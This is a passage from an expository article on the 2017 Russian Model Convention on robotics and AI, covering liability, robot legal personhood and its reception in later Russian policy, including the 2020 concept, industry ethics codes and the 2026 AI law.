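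Naumov's 2024 article contains a narrower idea, a right to refuse digital technologies. It would apply only in areas defined by legislation, where a review by experts from several disciplines had raised concern about people's interests. In those areas, nobody would count as consenting by default, people could withdraw consent at any time, and those who refused would keep a non-digital alternative. Naumov criticises a 2022 Russian law that lets people keep their biometric data out of a state system only if they refuse in writing, in person, at a public services centre.

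This kind of right works at a bank, which can check a passport instead of a face. It would help the woman in the street only if the city could offer her a route that avoids the camera.

### Who answers for a robot

The convention gives the creators of robots some very general duties. They should try, where they can, to bring the greatest good to as many people as possible (article 18). They and their funders must also accept that their work is not purely technical, and try to prevent any serious negative consequences, including social and economic ones (article 19). These aims can conflict. A warehouse robot might make groceries slightly cheaper for a million customers but put 200 packers out of work, and neither article includes a way to weigh the savings against the lost jobs.

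Users also have general duties. Article 22 requires people to respect fundamental human rights and generally accepted morality whenever they use robots, even where no special law exists. Article 23 forbids treating robots in ways that diminish human dignity. This rule protects people rather than robots. If someone publicly beat a robot built to look like a neighbour, for example, the neighbour's dignity would be at stake.

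Article 28 makes the creators of robots responsible for compliance with the rules on how robots function, along with anyone else whose actions can affect compliance. National law or the circumstances of the case can override this default. If a delivery robot stops recognising kerbs, the responsible people might include its manufacturer, the firm that updated its software, an owner who skipped a service and a teenager who put a sticker over its camera. The article does not divide responsibility among them, and it is unclear whether it covers compensation.

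Article 28 also does not settle who is liable when investigators cannot establish which of the many possible parties caused the harm. A *Moscow Journal of International Law* article (2024) calls this a "responsibility gap" and proposes to fill it by making the person who controls the AI liable.

### Robots as persons

Under article 29, robots may take part in civil commerce as independent persons, and may own other robots, if the applicable law expressly provides for it. The article therefore does not itself give robots legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Without such a national law, a robot remains property. The article also has no rule on whether one country must recognize personhood granted by another. If a robot were a person in one country and signed a contract in another that treats it as a thing, the other party might not know whom to sue.

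The 2016 robotics bill shows what such a national law could look like. Arkhipov and Naumov proposed that a robot become a robot-agent in two steps. The manufacturer would enter the model, not each machine, in a state register, and the owner would then publicly declare that a particular robot had begun to operate as a robot-agent. Registration would be voluntary. Until both steps were complete, the robot's actions would count as those of its holder (whoever used it as its owner or tenant, or on some other legal basis).

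A robot-agent would answer for its debts with its own property. It could act as its owner's or holder's representative if there were a public declaration and an electronically signed record in its system. It could work only in fields the government allowed. It would need an emergency function to report a legal dispute it could not resolve. Anyone dealing with it could use this function to suspend matters until a human or corporate owner or holder stepped in. Only a human or corporate owner could represent it in court.

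The bill modelled the legal personhood of robot-agents on that of companies, using the theory that a company is a legal fiction created by law. It compared the person who manages a robot-agent to a company's highest governing body. The manager would control the robot by changing its software settings.

### A broken contract and an injury

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company owns and operates a robot-agent and has given it property worth 300,000 roubles. The robot agrees in its own name to deliver goods to a shop but fails to do so, and the shop loses 500,000 roubles. The owner and holder are liable only up to the value of the property they transferred to the robot. If the robot has earned nothing of its own, the shop therefore gets at most 300,000 roubles from the company and the robot together.

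On the way back to its depot, the robot runs into a pedestrian, whose injuries cost her 2 million roubles. The bill would treat a robot as a "source of increased danger" if its design or settings made harm more likely because people could not fully control it. For this purpose a robot-agent counts as property again, and its holder is liable regardless of fault, as for any other dangerous object. Russian law has had this rule for dangerous objects since the Civil Code of 1922, according to *Could Robot be a Legal Subject?* (Gadzhiev and Voynikanis, 2018). The provision on such cases does not cap liability, so the pedestrian can claim the full 2 million from the company.

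The difference is reasonable because the shop chose to deal with the robot and could have asked for a guarantee, as people do with a small limited company, while the pedestrian had no such choice. But the bill did not require owners to publish how much property a robot held, and the state register would list only models. Unless later legislation filled the gap, the shop would have to trust that the robot could pay its debts.

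In both cases the company is not liable if it proves that the developer, manufacturer or maintenance firm caused the problem. That firm is then liable regardless of fault, and the bill does not cap its liability. The shop could therefore recover more if a software defect caused the breach than if the company ran the robot badly.

The bill also allowed one robot-agent to hold another. The holding robot would be liable for injuries even without fault, but probably only up to the value of its own property. A company could then shield itself by making a robot with very little money the holder of a dangerous one, and the pedestrian's compensation would be capped in much the same way as the shop's. The government could have prevented this through its power to restrict what robot-agents do, but the bill did not require it to.

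### The case against robot persons

Aleksey Anisimov (2026) collects the main objections to robot personhood in *Legal personality of robots*. Robots have no consciousness or will of their own, and no interests that need protection for their own sake. A human decision lies behind almost everything they do. Personhood might bring unwelcome rights as well as duties, perhaps even a claim not to be switched off. A company could also blame its robot for a mistake and leave the victim with a "digital scapegoat" that has no assets.

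The objection about consciousness is the least convincing, because the law has never reserved personhood for conscious beings. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis point out that *persona* originally meant an actor's mask, and that Roman lawyers used it for a role rather than the human being behind it. Indian courts have recognised Hindu idols as legal persons, and in 2000 India's Supreme Court recognised the Sikh scripture as one. Some countries once treated ships as legal persons too. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis therefore judge robot personhood by its benefits and drawbacks, and above all by whether it would distribute responsibility more efficiently.

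The analogy with companies only partly passes that test. A company can own property and go bankrupt without having a mind, and so could a robot. But a company acts through directors, whom courts can often hold personally accountable if they abuse its limited liability. The bill also provided for human managers, but a robot-agent might sign thousands of contracts that none of them had read.

Legal personhood is not needed for the benefit its supporters cite, which is that a victim could claim against the robot's insurance without having to trace a chain of fault. Many countries make drivers insure their cars, and the insurer pays without anyone treating the car as a person.

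Contracts do not obviously require it either. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis cite a 2005 UN convention on electronic communications. Its official commentary attributes a computer's operations to the person or company it runs for. The commentary also mentions the possibility of future systems that learn and change their own instructions, and attributing their operations to the owner may seem less fair. The bill would mainly add a limit on what the owner can lose. That might encourage people to use trading robots, at some cost to those who deal with them.

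The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 held that, for the time being, humans rather than robots should be liable for damage. For the long term, it suggested making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", which would be liable for any damage they caused and might have rights and duties when they dealt independently with others. The Russian bill would have made robots liable under their contracts but left liability for physical injuries mainly with people and companies. The scapegoat objection is therefore stronger against the Parliament's idea, because an electronic person would stand between the victim and the manufacturer when a robot injured someone.

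Hundreds of scientists, engineers and lawyers made a similar objection in an open letter to the European Commission. According to Anisimov, they thought that science fiction had distorted the Parliament's view of robots and that electronic personhood would end human responsibility. The resolution was only a recommendation. In 2020 the Parliament stressed that whatever an AI does results, directly or indirectly, from the actions of the people who created, deployed or configured it.

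Anisimov found that no country has given robots legal personhood, and treated Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia as symbolic. Article 29 therefore has no national law to apply to at present, and all robots are still property.

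## Reception in Russia and later Russian rules

The convention was a private draft, and no state appears to have adopted it. There is good evidence that Russian officials paid attention to it, but no firm evidence that anyone used it. Some later Russian rules resemble it closely, although this proves little by itself, because lawyers working on the same problem often arrive at the same ideas.

### The State Duma and the Foreign Ministry

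Realnoe Vremya reported in 2017 that the draft had gone to the State Duma (the lower house of parliament), the Foreign Ministry and Russia's representative at the UN. Sergei Zhigarev, who chaired the Duma's committee on economic policy, industry, innovation and entrepreneurship, confirmed to RBC through an aide that the committee planned to consider the convention in the first half of 2018, along with proposals for robotics legislation. After a broad public discussion, the document would then go to the lower house.

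Zhigarev sat on Robopravo's expert council and wrote the foreword to the digest that published the convention. In the foreword, he suggested that the convention might become a first step towards global cooperation. His support shows that the centre had a well-placed ally, but it is weak evidence of what other Duma members thought.

No record of the committee's review appears to be public. It is also unclear what the Duma could have done with the text. The Duma ratifies treaties negotiated by the executive and passes Russian laws, but a private draft of international rules is neither a treaty nor a bill. The committee could have held a hearing or put some of the articles into a bill of its own, but it could not have brought the convention into force.

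The convention also fitted poorly with the government's plans. The same digest reprinted a news report of 28 November 2017 in which Savva Shipov, a deputy economy minister, said that officials were trying to move from concepts and programmes to specific amendments for 2018 and 2019. However, Ruslan Ibragimov, a vice-president of the telecoms company MTS who led the working group on regulation in the state's Digital Economy programme, expected that a draft concept for regulating AI and robots might be ready in 2018.

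### The discussion of May 2019

The best-documented discussion of the draft took place at RIAC on 20 May 2019, eighteen months after publication. Neznamov and Naumov presented it to an audience that included a Foreign Ministry department head, a special representative of the president, an adviser to the interior minister, Microsoft's technology policy director and a military researcher.

Ilya Rogachev, who headed the ministry's department for new challenges and threats, said that such a document had to take politics into account. States were still studying how to use robots and AI as weapons, and he thought it might be difficult to agree on universal rules in areas close to their national interests. The weak outcome of the weapons talks in Geneva in November 2026 supports his view. He was perhaps too pessimistic about civilian AI, since the Council of Europe adopted a binding treaty in 2024.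 The Model Convention covers both military and civilian uses, so a dispute over military robots could hold up agreement on much easier matters, such as recording what a delivery robot does.

Andrey Krutskikh, the president's special representative for international cooperation on information security, thought that legal standards for AI and robotics would work best under the auspices of the UN. He recalled that the General Assembly had adopted a Russian resolution on information security. Article 41 of the convention allows for such a UN role. But governments negotiate UN texts, so a draft by two lawyers could at most be a starting point for a delegation that chose to sponsor it.

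Vladimir Ovchinsky, the interior minister's adviser, did not think it was enough to treat AI as part of information and communication technologies. His objection bears on Krutskikh's suggestion, because a resolution on information security is a reasonable precedent for rules about the hacking of robots but offers little help with surgical robots or shutdown buttons.

Elena Seredkina's German examples supported separate rules for each technology rather than a general convention. Russia has since partly adopted this approach.

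Neznamov and Naumov promised a revised draft that would take account of the proposals. They planned to present it at RIAC's second conference on AI and send it to the Foreign Ministry, international organisations and other institutions. No revised draft appears to have come out.

### The government's concept of 2020

In August 2020, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed order 2129-r, which approved the concept that Ibragimov had expected in 2018. The *Concept for the Development of Regulation of AI and Robotics Technologies until 2024* (Government of the Russian Federation, 2020) is a policy document rather than a law, and it instructs federal bodies to follow it when they make policy and regulations. Several passages cover similar subjects to the convention, and a few use similar wording.

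| Subject | Model Convention, 2017 | Government concept, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm on a machine's own initiative | Nobody may create robots able to do this, unless the convention provides otherwise (article 7) | As a general rule, the state should restrict the development, circulation and use of such systems |
| Safety and other aims | Human safety always comes before all other aims in creating robots (article 20) | Human wellbeing and safety should come before other aims in development and use |
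| Human control | As far as possible and justified (article 15); direct control of harmful effects of high-danger robots (article 14) | As far as the required autonomy and other circumstances allow |
| Red button and black box | Required (articles 16 and 17) | Officials should clarify whether and when potentially harmful systems need them |
| Danger of AI | Presumed until someone proves otherwise (article 31) | The use of AI or robots alone is no reason for restrictions |
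| Telling people that they are dealing with a machine | Required, with exceptions for robots (article 25) but none for AI (article 32) | Possibly worth working out where there is a real risk to people's rights |

The rule on deliberate harm is the closest match. The convention and the concept both describe machines able to harm a person purposefully and on their own initiative, in almost the same Russian words. The concept weakens the rule by turning a ban into a restriction that applies "as a general rule". It also extends the rule beyond robots to AI systems, and to people who sell or use a system that somebody else built.

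This shared phrase is the best evidence of borrowing from the convention, but it is not conclusive. The concept lists Russia's national AI strategy, the Digital Economy programme and a strategy for the information society among the documents it takes into account, but not the convention. It names no individual drafters, so it does not show whether Neznamov or Naumov took part.

A 2017 article by Ibragimov and Taisia Chirkova in the journal *Legal Insight* is another possible source. It proposed principles for programs and robots, including one of not harming people, society, the state or humanity. Ibragimov and Chirkova wanted a future concept to include the fair distribution of responsibility and a rule that regulation should not hold back technical progress. Robopravo reprinted the piece as its article of the month, in the same issue as the convention. Ibragimov's role in the state programme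 gave these ideas a more direct route into government policy than the convention had.

The concept takes nearly the opposite position to the convention on the presumption of danger. Under the concept, officials should not restrict a spam filter or a power-grid controller merely because it uses AI. They should weigh the size and likelihood of the possible harm against the expected benefit, and restrict a system only where the risk to life and health is high. The grid controller might face special rules, but the filter almost certainly would not.

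This avoids the main weakness in Neznamov's argument, because a tiny chance of disaster no longer justifies intervention regardless of cost. The concept still requires a reasoned assessment of risks to life, health and national security. But it has no special rule for irreversible harm, where weighing costs and benefits depends on estimates that may be little better than guesses.

The concept keeps human control only in the looser form of article 15. It has no general counterpart to article 14, which, read literally, would require someone to control a driverless car directly. Russian transport law mostly prohibited or severely limited vehicles that operate automatically without a person, and the concept treats this similar restriction as a problem to solve.

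Article 17 of the convention leaves open who would use the red button, but the concept mentions consumers who need to stop a system in a critical situation. It also states the purpose of the black box, which is to establish how harm occurred. However, the same chapter advises against any additional restrictions on consumer AI before 2024, so neither device was likely to become compulsory soon.

The concept's chapter on liability does not rely on robot personhood. According to the concept, the technology does not yet call for radical changes to legal responsibility. It recommends that officials work out who is liable for highly autonomous systems, improve the rules on liability without fault where necessary, and consider insurance and compensation funds.

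The concept also called for Russians to take an active part in drafting international rules, above all at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the UN. Krutskikh had favoured the UN a year earlier. The Council of Europe stopped being an option when Russia's membership ended in 2022, two years before the Council adopted its AI convention.

### The ethics code and the robot guidelines

The government's concept encouraged voluntary codes of ethics, and Russia's AI industry produced one in 2021. The AI Alliance, a Russian industry association, says it created the AI Ethics Code on the web page for its *Guiding principles for General-Purpose Robots*. According to that page, the Code is addressed to the state, developers, businesses, scientists, users and everyone else who creates, introduces or uses AI. This is almost as broad as the list in article 1 of the convention.

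The Code's stated tasks are to recommend ethical decisions, to reduce the risk of uses that violate people's rights, and to help the state, developers, researchers and society work together. None of these tasks requires presuming that AI is dangerous. The Alliance's description credits no individual authors. The Code's broad audience is weak evidence of borrowing, since almost any general code of ethics would address the same groups.

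The guidelines for general-purpose robots supplement the Code and are closer to the convention's subject. In its announcement, AI Alliance (2024) defined such a robot as a machine that can do a wide range of tasks, move by itself, perceive its surroundings and interact with people. The Alliance thus defined one kind of robot, whereas Neznamov and Naumov had left the meaning of "robot" to national usage. The guidelines apply only to civilian machines, so they have no counterpart to the convention's military chapter.

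The announced principles include controllability and safety throughout a robot's life, transparency, privacy, and attention to workers' rights and interests. The controllability principle matches article 15 in substance. The principle on workers is more specific than the general duty in article 19. An employer who followed it would at least have to consider the 200 packers a warehouse robot might replace. The list is not exhaustive, and it contains neither a presumption of danger nor legal personhood for robots.

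The Alliance presents the guidelines as based on the Code, and its announcement does not mention the 2017 convention. The announcement names the organisations that helped write the guidelines, including research institutes, two centres at Sber (Russia's largest bank) and the philosophy faculty of Moscow State University. It does not name the people involved, so either of the convention's authors could have contributed through one of these bodies.

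Six organisations signed on 12 December 2024, and five of them had helped to write the text. The Alliance's page lists six signatories in total. Voluntary adoption evidently does not guarantee that anyone beyond the drafters will join, even when an industry association promotes the text. Article 38 of the convention also relies on voluntary adoption.

### The AI law of 2026

Russia's first dedicated AI law mainly supports large AI models. It began as a bill on the principles of state regulation of AI, which the president's council on civil legislation criticised, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2026 the government prepared another version, which RT's *A new version of the AI bill* (2026) described as a move from strict regulation of the industry to stimulating it. This version concentrated on the largest models and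 excluded most small neural networks.

The State Duma (2026) announced on 25 June that its council had circulated the government's bill. The Moskva news agency (2026) reported that at first reading the bill already applied to large foundation models with at least one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The Duma passed the law on 8 July, and President Putin signed it on 26 July, a month after the council circulated the bill.

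Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) gives the final definition of a large foundation model as a program that performs intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or above human results. The model must have a billion parameters, be usable for many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. The law does not cover robots as such. A delivery robot whose small vision model only recognises kerbs falls outside it. If a large foundation model controls the robot, the law applies to the model but not to the robot's motors or sensors. A firm that adapts such a model for its robots may itself count as a developer.

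By contrast, only four of the Model Convention's 42 articles deal specifically with AI, and most of the others concern robots. The Russian law may apply to a chatbot even though almost none of the convention's safety rules do.

The law creates two categories of favoured model, "national" and "sovereign". Both must be developed by a Russian company under Russian control, answer users from data centres in Russia, and comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". National models may contain open foreign components, while sovereign models may use only Russian ones, according to *Putin Signed a Framework Law on AI* (Goncharuk, 2026) in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the government can reserve sensitive uses, such as state information systems, for these two categories.

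Developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, set operating rules and keep enough technical documentation for others to assess whether the model is safe. Pepeliaev Group points out that these duties do not apply to other developers. A company that never seeks either status therefore has fewer safety duties under this law than one that does, even if its model is just as capable. These rules are better suited to controlling what state bodies use than to protecting against dangerous AI, and they differ greatly from the universal presumption in article 31.

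The rules on labelling also differ from the convention, whose Article 32 makes disclosure compulsory. Someone who creates a video with a large model has the right to mark it as AI-generated, and large online platforms must provide a way to do so. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) describes the labelling as voluntary, so a person who posts a fake video can leave the label off.

The original bill divided liability among the participants in detail. The final law provides for liability only in principle, and as of early August the authorities had not introduced specific penalties. In this respect the law is as incomplete as article 28 of the convention. The law also defines a large model as a computer program, so it does not expressly grant the personhood that article 29 would need.

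The first provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on labelling, copyright and the duties of favoured developers take effect on 1 March 2027. According to sl.legal, models already in use in a reserved sector on that date may stay in use until September 2032 if the data remain in Russia.

Judging by its content, the Model Convention seems to have had very little influence on the 2026 law. Neznamov and Naumov wanted countries to unify their rules, while the law gives special treatment to models that Russians build, own and run in Russia. The lack of a citation would be weaker evidence, because a federal law would not normally cite a private draft.

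### Scholars and later model texts

Neznamov, who co-wrote the convention, mentioned it with colleagues in a 2025 article on Russian regulation, but this is not independent evidence of its reception. It is not established how widely other Russian scholars have cited or criticised it. The drafters' expertise may have had more influence than the convention itself. Naumov, for example, was one of four leaders of the team that wrote *Legal Aspects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Naumov, Chekhovskaya, Braginets and colleagues, 2021), a report by HSE University in Moscow.

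The similarities between the convention and the draft CIS model law on AI technologies, which Tereschenko and Tokolov criticised, suggest that the CIS drafters may have borrowed from the convention, but do not prove it. The shared phrase "people, society and the state", for example, is common in Russian policy documents. If the CIS drafters did use the convention, they also repeated its failure to specify who owes which duty.

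Another Russian, the Kazan law professor Ildar Begishev, has since drafted a complete international treaty banning autonomous weapons, the *United Nations Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Use* (2026). Despite the name, it is a private proposal. Begishev describes it as the first convention of its kind in the history of international law, which is defensible because the Model Convention does not explicitly ban autonomous weapons. However, his 45 references do not include the 2017 draft, so a reader would not learn that Russian lawyers had addressed some of the same issues nine years earlier.

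Begishev would prohibit weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control", which requires that people understand the system and its surroundings, can intervene in time, monitor it throughout and remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. States would have to declare such weapons within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force and destroy or modify them within eight months. A new organisation would send inspectors. The 2017 draft has no comparable means of enforcing its military articles.

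Begishev's draft is less strict than the Model Convention in one respect. It exempts systems that work for a limited time in a limited area under an operator who supervises them continuously and can stop them. Article 14 of the Model Convention requires direct control and would probably not allow this.

An annex lists technical features that ensure human control, including an emergency shutdown for the operator and a record of everything the system does. These closely resemble the convention's red button and black box. Their appearance in a text that does not cite the convention shows how easily such ideas recur, which is a reason for caution in attributing the similar passages in the government's concept to the convention.

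Like the 2017 text, Begishev's draft has no article on how states join or when the treaty enters into force, although its deadlines for declaring and destroying weapons run from the date of entry into force.
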